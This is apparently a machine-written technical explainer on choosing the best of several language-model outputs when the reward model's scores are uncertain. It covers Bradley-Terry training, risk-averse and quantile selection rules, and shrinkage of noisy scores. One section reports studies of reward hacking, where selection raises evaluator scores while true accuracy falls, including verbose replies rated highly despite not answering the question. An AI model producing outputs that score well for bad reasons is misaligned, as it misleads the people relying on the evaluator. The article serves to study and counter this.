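# Using an evaluator's uncertainty when choosing the best of several outputs

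## Choosing one output from many with an uncertain evaluator

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a generative model, usually a language model, without retraining it. The model writes N outputs for the same prompt, an evaluator scores each one, and the system keeps the output with the highest score. Because scores can be wrong, some evaluators also estimate how far off each score might be. A designer then has to decide whether to prefer a high but doubtful score over a lower one that is almost certainly right. To combine the score with its uncertainty, researchers have proposed subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, multiplying the score by a discount, converting scores to ranks, or computing the probability that one output is better than another. Each method gives every output a single number, called the selection index, and the system selects the output with the largest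 index.

### Best-of-N and the reward model

Take an arithmetic word problem as the prompt. The language model first writes N solutions independently of one another, and because it picks each word partly at random, the solutions differ. Together they form the candidate pool. A reward model, which is a second neural network, then reads the problem alongside each solution and outputs a number that is supposed to track quality. Last, the system returns the candidate with the largest number:

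chosen output = the yᵢ with the largest r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

Here x is the prompt, the yᵢ are the candidates and r is the score. When N = 1, the user gets an ordinary output of the model. The procedure needs only samples from the model, so a company can apply it to a model whose weights it cannot see, as Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues note in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026).

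Reward models mostly learn from comparisons. A judge, often a person, reads one prompt and two outputs and marks the better output. The three training sets in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, hold roughly 62,000 to 273,000 such pairs. To turn the choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, survey its uses from sports rankings to language models. The formula is

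P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. Each pair adds a loss of −log σ(d), where d is the lead of the preferred output. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred output leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1, in which case the next update pushes the two scores toward the right order.

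Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Add some number C(x) to the reward of every output for prompt x, and it cancels:

[r(x, y) + C(x)] − [r(x, y′) + C(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

Adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every output for prompt x changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the training loss. C(x) can differ between prompts because judges compare only outputs for the same prompt. Fang and colleagues give the general condition that comparisons determine rewards up to a single shared constant only if a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other. No such chain runs from one prompt to another, so the comparisons give no basis for ranking a reward of 3 on one prompt above a reward of 2 on another. They do determine the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward would change a predicted probability of 0.73 to 0.88.

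The constant has no effect on plain best-of-N, because it shifts every score in the pool by the same amount, but it can distort the choice when uncertainty is also used. Suppose two reward models score outputs P and Q, and the designer treats the gap between their scores as uncertainty. The first model gives P 2.0 and Q 0.8, and the second gives P 0.0 and Q 0.8. P has the better average, but the models differ by two points on P and agree exactly on Q, so Q looks like the safe choice. Adding 2 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its predictions about comparisons, but now P gets 2.0 from both models while Q gets 0.8 and 2.8, so P looks safe instead. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a term to the training objective that pushes the two rewards in each pair to sum to about zero, and *RewardUQ* uses the same kind of term.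 Reward models that learn from direct labels, such as whether a summary is factually correct, do not have this problem.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preferences can be represented on a single scale. If they are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of rewards can reproduce them.

### Uncertainty about the reward and noise in the judgments

A comparison can be hard to predict for two reasons. Judges may split over two equally good outputs, in which case more data will not make the next judgment any more predictable. Or the reward model may have been trained on too few outputs of a certain kind to learn their reward. This second kind of doubt, about the true reward, is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data could reduce it. *RewardUQ* explains that under the Bradley-Terry model, each output has one definite reward and all the noise is in the judge's choice, which is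 a coin flip with probability σ(d). After a million judgments on two equally good outputs, an evaluator could estimate their reward difference d to be very close to zero and would still predict the next judgment no better than a coin toss.

Some reward models treat the reward as random and learn to output its mean and variance. That variance can reflect disagreement among judges, so a large one may mean only that tastes differ. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses datasets in which several annotators judged each pair, so the split of votes measures the disagreement directly. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement due to errors, such as those caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, from real differences in belief and experience. A penalty on epistemic uncertainty steers selection away from outputs that the evaluator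 cannot judge well, but the same penalty on annotator disagreement avoids outputs that divide people, which may be unwanted. The rules compared below are about epistemic uncertainty.

Three methods for producing an uncertainty number are common:

- An ensemble is a set of reward models that differ in their random starting weights or their training sample, and each of them scores the same output. The mean of those scores serves as the score r, and their standard deviation as its error size s.
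- A Bayesian approximation starts from one trained model and estimates which other weights would fit the comparisons nearly as well; Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, describe those weights with a bell curve around the trained ones. Carrying the bell curve through the model gives each output a mean reward and a variance, which should be larger for outputs unlike the training data.
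- A prediction-error detector, such as the one from Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, is an extra network that learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical outputs. Its squared error on a new output is the uncertainty number, small for familiar kinds of output and large for strange ones.

Ensembles and Bayesian approximations express uncertainty in units of reward. A squared prediction error is not in those units, so Yu and colleagues rescale both the error and the reward to unit variance before combining them. None of the three measures is guaranteed to be higher when the evaluator is wrong. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues show a long-winded reply that every member of an ensemble rated as good even though it did not answer the question.

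### Reward hacking

The main reason to estimate the evaluator's uncertainty is reward hacking, in which selection raises the evaluator's score while true quality stalls or falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines reward hacking as a drop in expected true reward past some threshold of selection pressure, while the expected score keeps rising.

Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 responses from each of three small language models to each of 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems with known answers. OASST-RM-2.1, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, scored the responses, and true reward was whether a response's answer was correct. The score of the selected response kept rising with N, while accuracy peaked and then fell. At N = 256, Llama-3.2-3B was 0.51 percentage points less accurate than with no selection,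 and Qwen3.5-4B was 1.50 points less accurate. Qwen's accuracy peaked at N = 1, so no amount of selection helped. Gemma-2-2B still gained 4.23 points at N = 256, though it gained 4.84 at smaller values of N.

These losses are modest, and they depend on the evaluator. When a stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the outputs, choosing from N = 256 raised accuracy by 23.71 points for Gemma, 15.92 for Llama and 3.11 for Qwen. Yu and colleagues measured a larger loss with Llama-3.2-3B and an OASST reward model, where GSM8K accuracy fell from 79.3% at the best N to 71.5% at N = 512.

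Schweisthal and colleagues mainly study how to pick N when true rewards are scarce. Let F be the share of the language model's outputs that score below a given output. Ignoring ties, best-of-N returns that output N·F^(N−1) times as often as a single draw would. One rated response per prompt, plus a pool of unrated responses to estimate F, is therefore enough to estimate accuracy at every N. However, the estimates are noisy for large N, and choosing the N with the highest estimate gave Qwen worse results than no selection in 73% of repeated trials. A more cautious rule, which chose N by a lower confidence bound on the improvement and used N = 1 when no bound was positive, reduced that rate to 14%. The cautious rule also reduced the benefit of selection when the evaluator was good. For Gemma with the Skywork scores, the average gain fell from 22.91 to 20.57 points. The uncertainty here is about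 which N to use, but choosing among outputs involves the same tradeoff between avoiding harm and keeping gains.

The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, but Yu and colleagues give a more specific reason why a larger pool can make results worse. A reward model is roughly right about outputs that resemble its training data, but a larger pool is more likely to contain an unusual output that scores well for a bad reason, such as its formatting.

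Reward hacking is far from universal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested 13 reward models on five tasks and checked whether the answers with the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. This happened in six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation. The pools had only 32 candidates per prompt, so a decline that begins at N = 100 would not have appeared.

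The same paper shows theoretically that a larger N never hurts on average if each score is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise of equal size for every output. If the noise is largest for the worst outputs, best-of-N can do worse than random choice, because the most extreme scores then come from the noisiest outputs. In simulations of this case, selection failed even with ranking accuracy as high as 0.83. An evaluator that ranks most pairs correctly can therefore be poor at picking the best output from a large pool, and it would help to know which scores are noisy.

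### Only the order matters

Best-of-N uses the selection index only to find the largest value. Applying any increasing function to the finished index, such as doubling or cubing it, preserves the order of the outputs and therefore the choice. Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for plain scores, showing that the expected true reward of best-of-N, at every N, depends on the scores only through their ranks.

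This freedom covers the finished index and nothing earlier. A function that someone applies to the reward before merging it with the uncertainty can change the choice. Consider a pool of three candidates, written as (score, uncertainty): A (2.0, 1.5), B (1.6, 0.5) and C (1.0, 0.1). A has the best score and the most doubt, C is mediocre and nearly certain, and B lies between them. Let the index be the score minus the uncertainty, and bring in a cube at different points:

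| Selection index | A | B | C | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus uncertainty | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.90 | B |
| The same index, cubed | 0.13 | 1.33 | 0.73 | B |
| Cubed score minus uncertainty | 6.50 | 3.60 | 0.90 | A |
| Cubed score minus converted uncertainty | −10.00 | 0.26 | 0.70 | C |

Cubing the finished index doesn't change which output wins. Cubing the score first makes the gaps between scores much larger but leaves the uncertainties unchanged, so A wins. The last row also converts the uncertainty to the new scale, using the usual approximation that a small error s in r becomes an error of 3r²·s in r³, though this is crude for an error as large as A's. The penalty on A is then so large that C wins. Designers have no particular reason to cube rewards, but they often normalize them, compress them or replace them with quantiles, which can change the winner in the same way.

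Even without any such transformation, the rules compared below pick different candidates from these three. A has the highest score. B ranks first if the uncertainty is subtracted once, and C ranks first if it is subtracted twice, which gives index values of −1.0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.8 for C. Which choice is correct depends on what the selection is meant to achieve.

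## What different goals imply: expected reward, risk aversion and quantiles

The pool is the same as before, A (2.0, 1.5), B (1.6, 0.5) and C (1.0, 0.1), but each pair is now (mu, sigma), the mean and standard deviation of the posterior. The posterior is the belief about a candidate's true reward given all the evidence, and we assume for now that it is Gaussian (a bell curve). For A, the best guess is 2.0, and the true reward has a 68% chance of lying between 0.5 and 3.5. A designer who can state the goal of the selection can calculate the right index from these beliefs.

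### Expected reward

The simplest goal is the highest true reward on average. The expected reward of a candidate is the mean of the belief about it, so

index = mu

If the goal is to maximize expected reward, sigma doesn't matter and A is the best choice. A could be worth 0.5 or less, but it is just as likely to be worth 3.5 or more, and the two cancel in the average. Over many prompts, a system that passes over the output with the largest mu because that estimate is uncertain earns less total reward, provided the evaluator's beliefs are right on average.

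A raw score is usually not a correct estimate of the expected reward mu, because the highest scores from a noisy evaluator tend to overstate the reward. A designer who wants the highest expected reward therefore still needs the error size s to calculate mu. Once mu is correct, a further penalty on the uncertainty sigma makes sense only if the designer has a different goal.

### Exponential utility and the penalty on variance

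A designer may feel that a bad answer does more harm than an equally surprising good answer does good. Economists model this by converting reward into utility with a function u(r) that flattens out as reward rises, and then maximizing the average of u(r). A convenient choice is exponential utility:

u(r) = −exp(−gamma·r), with gamma > 0

A larger gamma means a stronger aversion to risk. To get the index, average this utility over the bell curve. The reward r appears in the exponent twice, once from the utility and once from the bell curve, and completing the square separates the parts:

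−gamma·r − (r − mu)² / (2·sigma²) = −(r − mu + gamma·sigma²)² / (2·sigma²) − gamma·mu + gamma²·sigma²/2

The first term on the right belongs to another bell curve of the same width, whose total probability is 1. The other terms do not contain r, so they come out of the average unchanged:

average utility = −exp(−gamma·[mu − (gamma/2)·sigma²])

This rises with the expression in square brackets, so the order of the candidates depends only on that expression:

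index = mu − (gamma/2)·sigma²

The index is also the certainty equivalent, meaning the guaranteed reward that the designer would find exactly as good as the uncertain one.

For the pool, the index is 2.0 − 1.125·gamma for A, 1.6 − 0.125·gamma for B and 1.0 − 0.005·gamma for C. A has the highest index if gamma is below 0.4, B if it is between 0.4 and 5, and C if it is above 5. A fair coin flip between a reward of 0 and a reward of 2 has a certainty equivalent of 0.81 at gamma = 0.4 and 0.14 at gamma = 5. A designer who keeps C would therefore give up the coin flip for a guaranteed 0.14, which is extremely cautious.

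The penalty is proportional to the variance, sigma squared, so it is almost zero for small uncertainties and quickly becomes prohibitive as they grow. A has three times the sigma of B but nine times the penalty. At gamma = 1, the penalty equals 0.75 sigma for A, 0.25 sigma for B and 0.05 sigma for C, so no single multiple of sigma can reproduce it.

The right value of gamma also depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward doubles mu but quadruples the variance, so the designer must halve gamma to keep the same choices. A value of gamma that worked with one reward model therefore generally won't suit another with a different scale.

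Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the choice of output, because it raises every index by the same amount. This matters for reward models that learn from comparisons, which don't determine the constant for each prompt. With most other utility functions, adding a constant can change the choice. With u(r) = √r, a guaranteed reward of 0.6 is better than a coin flip between 0 and 2 (a utility of 0.77 against 0.71). Add 1 to every reward, and the coin flip becomes better (1.37 against 1.26). According to *Constant Exchange Risk Properties*, only linear and exponential utility functions avoid this, under some regularity conditions. A designer who maximizes expected utility and wants the constant to have no effect can therefore use only mu, mu − (gamma/2)·sigma², or a version that rewards variance.

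### Quantiles and the penalty on standard deviation

Another designer might want a kind of guarantee: a level of reward that the chosen output has a 90% chance of exceeding, with that level as high as possible. This level is the 10th percentile of the belief. More generally, the alpha-quantile is the smallest value t for which the probability of a reward of t or less is at least alpha. A Gaussian reward equals mu + sigma·Z, where Z follows the standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so

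index = mu + z·sigma

where Z has probability alpha of falling below z. The value of z is 0 for the median, −1.28 for the 10th percentile and −1.64 for the 5th. Here the penalty is on the standard deviation. For quantiles below the median, this is the lower confidence bound with beta = −z, though that index also has a separate justification from guarantees about regret.

A and B tie when 2.0 + 1.5z = 1.6 + 0.5z, which gives z = −0.4, or about the 34th percentile. B and C tie at z = −1.5, or about the 7th. A therefore scores highest above the 34th percentile, B between the 7th and the 34th, and C below the 7th. The coefficient at the second tie is 3.75 times the coefficient at the first under this rule, compared with 12.5 times under exponential utility.

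Manski (1986) developed quantile maximization into a general theory of choice in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1988. Two extreme cases were already famous. Rostek (2010) points out in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* that choosing the option with the best worst case maximizes the lowest quantile, and choosing the option with the best best case maximizes the highest. De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2020) mention practical uses of quantiles in *Do People Maximize Quantiles?* Banks use them under the name Value at Risk, and mining, oil and gas companies plan around the chance of exceeding a certain level of production.

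In Manski's theory, the quantile a person maximizes expresses their attitude to risk. The beliefs about A and B both put a 34% probability on a reward below 1.4. A is more likely than B to fall below any level lower than 1.4, and more likely to exceed any level higher than 1.4. Manski calls an option riskier than another if their cumulative probabilities cross once in this way, and proves that people who maximize a higher quantile are more willing to take the riskier option. The definition applies to any two Gaussian beliefs with different sigmas, because their cumulative probabilities cross exactly once.

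Manski also studies a related goal, maximizing the probability that the reward exceeds a fixed threshold T. For Gaussian beliefs, this means choosing the output with the highest (mu − T)/sigma. With T = 1.2, the probabilities are 70% for A, 79% for B and 2% for C, so B is chosen. C is chosen for thresholds below 0.85, and A for thresholds above 1.4. This goal suits tasks where an answer only has to be good enough, if someone can specify what reward counts as good enough.

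### Relabelling the reward

The main attraction of quantile goals is ordinal invariance, which means that the choice stays the same if someone relabels true reward with any increasing function. Expected value does not have this property. If one designer measures reward as r, a second as exp(r) and a third as −exp(−r), all three agree about which of any two outputs is better, but maximizing expected reward can lead them to different choices when the reward is uncertain.

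| Reward measured as | Expected value of A, B, C | Keeps | 20th percentile of A, B, C | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 2.00, 1.60, 1.00 | A | 0.74, 1.18, 0.92 | B |
| exp(r) | 22.76, 5.61, 2.73 | A | 2.09, 3.25, 2.50 | B |
| −exp(−r) | −0.42, −0.23, −0.37 | B | −0.48, −0.31, −0.40 | B |

The designers who maximize expected value disagree about which candidate to choose, but those who use the 20th percentile all choose B. They would also agree if they all used any other quantile, although the winner depends on which one they use. Manski's proof relies on the fact that an increasing function m preserves the order of the possible rewards, so the chance that the reward is at most t equals the chance that the relabelled reward is at most m(t). A candidate whose quantile was q therefore has quantile m(q) after relabelling, and the candidate with the highest q also has the highest m(q).

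Han (2014), in *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty*, uses Jensen's inequality to show why averages do not carry over like this. If the relabelling curves upward, as exp(r) does, relabelling the rewards and then averaging gives a higher value than averaging first and then relabelling. For Gaussian beliefs the difference grows with sigma, so uncertain candidates gain from a relabelling that curves upward and lose from one that curves downward.

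The last row of the table is the exponential-utility rule with gamma = 1. For someone who maximizes an expected value, changing the reward scale is the same as changing the attitude to risk. A designer therefore needs to know whether value is proportional to r or to −exp(−r) to decide how cautious the index should be.

Relabelling leaves a quantile choice unchanged only if the designer recalculates the quantile from the relabelled belief. The formula mu + z·sigma gives a quantile only when the belief is Gaussian, and if the belief about r is Gaussian, the belief about exp(r) is not. The mean and standard deviation of exp(r) are about 22.8 and 66.3 for A, 5.6 and 3.0 for B, and 2.7 and 0.3 for C. Subtracting 1.28 standard deviations from the mean gives −62 for A, 1.78 for B and 2.38 for C, so the formula picks C, although B has the highest true 10th percentile on every scale. The value for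 A is impossible, because exp(r) is never negative.

Quantiles are essentially the only goals of this type with full ordinal invariance. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, derived them from invariance and two other conditions, one being that a better distribution never gets a lower value. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, needed only the condition that relabelling the outcomes by any continuous increasing function relabels the value in the same way. They also proved a version for choices. Suppose that a ranking depends only on each option's probability distribution, that every option has a certainty equivalent, and that no such relabelling ever reverses the ranking. Then the ranking must follow some quantile, from best to worst or from worst to best, or treat all options as equal. Goals with an outside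 reference point, such as Manski's threshold and the win rate, can be exceptions to this result because the reference point changes along with the reward.

For Gaussian beliefs about r, the three goals compare as follows:

| Goal | Selection index | Changes to true reward that never affect the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward | mu | Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number |
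| Highest expected exponential utility, gamma fixed | mu − (gamma/2)·sigma² | Adding a constant |
| Highest alpha-quantile | mu + z·sigma | Any increasing function, with the quantile recalculated |

### What a quantile leaves out

The drawback of ordinal invariance is that a quantile does not depend on how good or bad the outcomes on either side of it are. Suppose output D has a reward of 1.0 with 95% probability and −100 with 5% probability, while output E has a guaranteed reward of 0.9. The 10th percentile is 1.0 for D and 0.9 for E, so the rule selects D despite its expected reward of −4.05. Replacing −100 with −1,000,000 would not change the choice. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) calls this property locality and shows that, under mild assumptions, it characterizes a wider family of generalized quantiles, which Frittelli and colleagues introduced in 2014.

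Manski concedes that someone who maximizes a quantile ignores the shape of the distribution above and below it, and finds the resulting ties unreasonable. Two options can tie at the chosen quantile even when one is better at some other quantiles and worse at none. Manski proposes comparing tied options at a second quantile, then a third if they are still tied, and so on. This handles exact ties, but it doesn't affect the choice between D and E, because D is already better at the 10th percentile. Rostek advises against quantile maximization wherever the spread of outcomes matters.

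The problem of ignoring the tail is less visible when beliefs are Gaussian, because mu and sigma fix the whole shape of the curve, and a larger sigma always lowers any quantile below the median. But assuming that beliefs are Gaussian can itself hide the tail. If an evaluator reports only mu and sigma, an output with a small risk of disaster can get the same index as one with ordinary uncertainty in both directions.

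Another objection to maximizing the median concerns repeated choices. Stuart Armstrong's *Median utility rather than mean?* (2015) uses the example of wearing a seatbelt. If the lifetime risk of a fatal crash without one is below 50%, the median outcome is survival either way, so someone who maximizes the median never buckles up because doing so is slightly inconvenient. Armstrong calls this ridiculous but replies that it comes from looking at seatbelts in isolation. Someone who chooses one policy for all of life's dangers together would take most precautions, because the combined risk would otherwise exceed 50%, but would still accept a chance of death just under 50%. Armstrong argues that as choices accumulate, the median tends to get closer to the mean, and maximizing one becomes more like maximizing the other.

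The same effect appears in best-of-N. Suppose a system answers n prompts, each with a pool like A, B and C and with independent errors, and the designer wants the highest 10th percentile of the average reward. Averaging divides the standard deviation by √n, so the 10th percentile is 2.0 − 1.28·1.5/√n for always keeping A and 1.6 − 1.28·0.5/√n for always keeping B. B is better for up to 10 prompts, and A is better for 11 or more. For a system that answers thousands of prompts, this goal gives almost the same choices as expected reward, and applying the 10th percentile to each prompt separately would give up reward for very little safety. If the evaluator makes the same mistake on every prompt, for example by overrating a certain style, averaging does not reduce the error and B remains the better choice. But with exponential utility of the total reward and independent errors, the best choice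 for each prompt does not depend on n, because the index for the total is the sum of the indices for the prompts.

Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, describe a related difficulty that arises even with a single decision. A designer can judge a selection rule in advance, over all the scores that might come in, or choose the best action after seeing the scores. The two approaches agree when the goal is the average, because choosing the highest posterior mean each time is also the best overall rule, but they generally differ when the goal is a quantile. Manski and Tetenov write that they do not know whether choosing by the posterior quantile, as mu + z·sigma does, has any justification when the rule is judged in advance.

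### Choosing the level

The theory does not determine which quantile to maximize. Han calls the median "rather arbitrary" and says any number between 0 and 1 would work equally well. Manski sees no compelling theoretical reason to treat the median, or any other quantile, as neutral toward risk. In the example pool, the choice of quantile alone determines which of the three candidates wins.

Defenders can reply that the quantile level is a preference, which theory does not supply, just as expected utility theory does not fix gamma. Rostek shows that if a person's choices satisfy five axioms, we can infer a unique level from them, which measures how averse the person is to bad outcomes. This makes the level measurable in principle, but it does not help a designer who has no settled preference.

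A more practical way to choose alpha is to decide how much worse it is to overestimate than to underestimate when making a prediction. Manski notes that the alpha-quantile is the best prediction of an uncertain number if overestimates are (1 − alpha)/alpha times as bad as underestimates of the same size. The 10th percentile corresponds to a ratio of 9 to 1. In the pool, A wins if the ratio is below about 1.9, and C wins only if it is above about 14. Most designers would find it easier to argue about this ratio than about a percentile, although the harm from a wrong prediction is not quite the same as the harm from a bad output.

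Fadina and colleagues find one condition that settles the quantile level. If the value must also follow decreasing functions, such as measuring badness instead of goodness, only the median is left (for distributions without gaps). This is little help to a cautious designer, because caution means treating bad surprises differently from good ones, and the condition rules that out. The median of a Gaussian belief is mu, so uncertainty again has no effect on the choice.

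### Whether rewards learned from comparisons have meaningful distances

Ordinal invariance is worth its drawbacks only if the distances between rewards are arbitrary. Rostek's main argument for quantiles concerns outcomes that people can rank but not measure, such as school grades or online ratings. To use expected utility, someone has to assign numbers to these outcomes, and the choice can then depend on which numbers they happened to assign.

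Rewards learned from comparisons are in between. A gap of 1 in a Bradley-Terry reward means that judges prefer the better output 73% of the time. But the model can be written in other equivalent forms. With v = exp(r), the probability that y beats y′ is v/(v + v′), and with w = −exp(−r), it is w′/(w + w′). All three forms make the same predictions about every comparison, and r, v and w are the three scales from the table above. A designer therefore cannot learn from comparison data, however much there is, which scale to average, and for this pool that choice determines whether A or B is selected.

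A designer who averages r assumes that value is proportional to the log-odds of winning a comparison. That is questionable, because the log-odds measure how consistently judges favour one output, which can differ from how much the difference matters. For example, the gap in r is 2.9 if 95% of judges prefer the reply with tidier formatting, but only 0.4 if 60% prefer the reply without a subtle factual error.

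Health economists face the same problem. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, point out that a choice shows only that the chosen option was at least as good as the others. To add up health benefits, economists need a scale on which a gain from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth as much as a gain from 0.6 to 0.8. They try to build one by asking people about tradeoffs, such as how much length of life they would give up for better health. Plain comparisons don't provide this information to a reward model. Its designer can collect ratings or tradeoffs, assume that the log-odds are close enough to value, or choose a goal that depends only on how the outputs are ranked.

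The problem disappears if only two outcomes are possible, as with a math answer that is either right or wrong, because the belief is then a single probability p of being right. Expected utility rises with p for any increasing utility function, so neither relabelling the reward nor risk aversion changes which answer is chosen. Manski and Tetenov prove a similar result for decision rules. If only two losses are possible in each state of the world, comparing average losses eliminates the same rules as comparing whole distributions of losses. Quantiles do badly here, because the median is the same for every answer with p above 0.5. The Gaussian formula can do worse still, by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right. Answers with a 10% and a 20% chance of being right have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, so subtracting two standard deviations from the mean gives −0.5 and −0.6, and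 the formula chooses the first.

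## Noisy scores of unequal precision and shrinkage toward the average

Choosing the candidate with the highest expected reward requires mu, but an evaluator usually gives only a raw score r and an error size s. Let the pairs A (2.0, 1.5), B (1.6, 0.5) and C (1.0, 0.1) now be values of (r, s). A's score of 2.0 is its unknown true reward plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Each score on its own is correct on average, but the highest score in a pool tends to be too high.

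### Why the highest score is too high

The top scorer has a score at least as high as the truly best candidate's and a true reward no higher, so its error (score minus true reward) is at least as large. The truly best candidate's error averages zero, so the top scorer's error averages zero or more, and more than zero if errors ever put the wrong candidate on top. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proposed a Bayesian correction.

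They also simulated a choice among three options, each with an error size of 1. The original paper understated the effect because of a mistake in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, give the right figures:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overstatement of the winner | Best option wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
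| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overstatement is largest when the options are hardest to tell apart, and it grows with their number. For 30 options it is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't by itself make the decision bad. If nothing distinguishes the candidates except their scores, and all the scores have the same error size, the top scorer is still the best choice. The only mistake is believing its score, and this matters if a system also uses the score to decide whether an answer is good enough to show. If the error sizes differ, the top scorer can be the wrong choice too.

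### Why noisy candidates collect at the top

Suppose the true rewards of a prompt's outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores half of the outputs with an error size of 0.5 and the other half with an error size of 2. Of the outputs that score above 3, 96% come from the noisier half. An output that scores 3 has an expected reward of 2.4 if it comes from the more precise half, but only 0.6 if it comes from the noisier half.

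The usual explanation, that noisy scores spread more widely, is incomplete. Evans, Rivest and Stark (2014) point out that two candidates of equal merit with symmetric errors each have a 50% chance of scoring higher, however noisy they are. A noisy candidate is more likely to come both first and last only when there are at least three candidates, because it can then come in the middle less often. With two, its chances of coming first and last must add up to 1, so both can't rise. If A, B and C all had the same true reward, A would get the highest score 45% of the time, B 30% and C 25%. Coming last is no worse for A than coming second, since best-of-N discards every candidate but the first.

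### The posterior mean

Before seeing any scores, a designer has some idea of what outputs for this prompt are worth. Suppose their true rewards follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation tau. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true reward R after a score of r is proportional to the prior probability of R times the probability that R produces the score r:

exp(−(R − m)² / (2·tau²)) · exp(−(r − R)² / (2·s²))

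Both exponents are quadratic in R, so their sum is quadratic as well, and the posterior is another bell curve. Its mean is at the peak, where the derivative of the summed exponent is zero:

(m − R)/tau² + (r − R)/s² = 0

Solving for R gives the posterior mean:

mu = m + [tau² / (tau² + s²)] · (r − m)

The remaining uncertainty is sigma² = tau²·s² / (tau² + s²).

The fraction in square brackets is the shrinkage factor. It is the share of a score's distance from the average that the designer should believe, close to 1 for a precise score and close to 0 for a very noisy one. If m is 0, shrinkage simply multiplies the score by a discount factor. With m = 0 and tau = 1, the pool becomes:

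| Candidate | Score r | Error size s | Shrinkage factor | mu | sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.45 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

B wins only because most of A's lead is probably error. The goal is still expected reward, with no aversion to risk.

Uncertainty can also help a candidate. If outputs for this prompt average m = 3, all three scores are below average and shrinkage raises them to 2.69 for A, 1.88 for B and 1.02 for C. A wins because its low score is much weaker evidence against it than C's is. With tau still at 1, A wins for any m above 1.35, C wins for any m below −1.53, and B wins in between. In a large pool, the highest scores are nearly always above average, so shrinkage nearly always hurts the noisy contenders. It can help them when the pool is small and every candidate scored badly.

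The spread of true rewards, tau, matters just as much. With m = 0, C wins if tau is below 0.62 and A wins if tau is above 2.78. An outlying score is probably an error when outputs barely differ in quality, but if they differ enormously, even A's rough score mostly reflects true quality.

Adding a constant to every reward or doubling every reward doesn't change the choice, as long as the designer adjusts r, m, tau and s to match. The same is true of any rule that maximizes expected reward.

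Designers seldom know m and tau, but they can estimate them from many scores, a method called empirical Bayes. The average score estimates m. The variance of the scores comes partly from real differences and partly from error, so subtracting the average s² from it gives an estimate of tau². The example pool is too small for this. Its three scores have a variance of 0.25, less than the average s² of 0.84, so the estimate of tau would be zero and shrinkage would give all three candidates the same value.

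*SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatic prompt optimization, applies the shrinkage formula to the measured gains from prompt changes. The estimated average gain was 1.02%, tau was 1.88% and the average error size was 3.05%. At that error size, the shrinkage factor is about 0.28, so a measured gain of 10% implies an expected gain of 3.5%.

Small errors in the estimated prior do little harm to selection. In *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*, Coey and Hung (2022) consider selecting a fixed share of many candidates to maximize their average true value. They prove that the loss from a slightly wrong prior is proportional to the square of the error in the prior. This is because a small error swaps only candidates that were nearly tied, so halving the error halves both the number of swaps and the loss from each. Using priors from more than four thousand internet experiments, they also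 found that empirical Bayes selection worked well with data from only a modest number of experiments. Their theorem applies to selecting a fixed share of a large field and does not cover choosing a single winner.

### Counting the same uncertainty twice

The shrinkage formula can also be written as a penalty on the raw score:

mu = r − [s² / (tau² + s²)] · (r − m)

With m = 0 and tau = 1, the penalty is 1.38 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.01 for C. A designer who doesn't know m and tau might subtract s instead, and for this pool that cruder penalty also leads to B. A penalty on a raw score can therefore serve the goal of expected reward. The same kind of penalty on a posterior mean leads somewhere else:

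| Selection index | A | B | C | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score r | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 | A |
| Raw score minus s | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.90 | B |
| Posterior mean mu | 0.62 | 1.28 | 0.99 | B |
| Posterior mean minus sigma | −0.22 | 0.83 | 0.89 | C |

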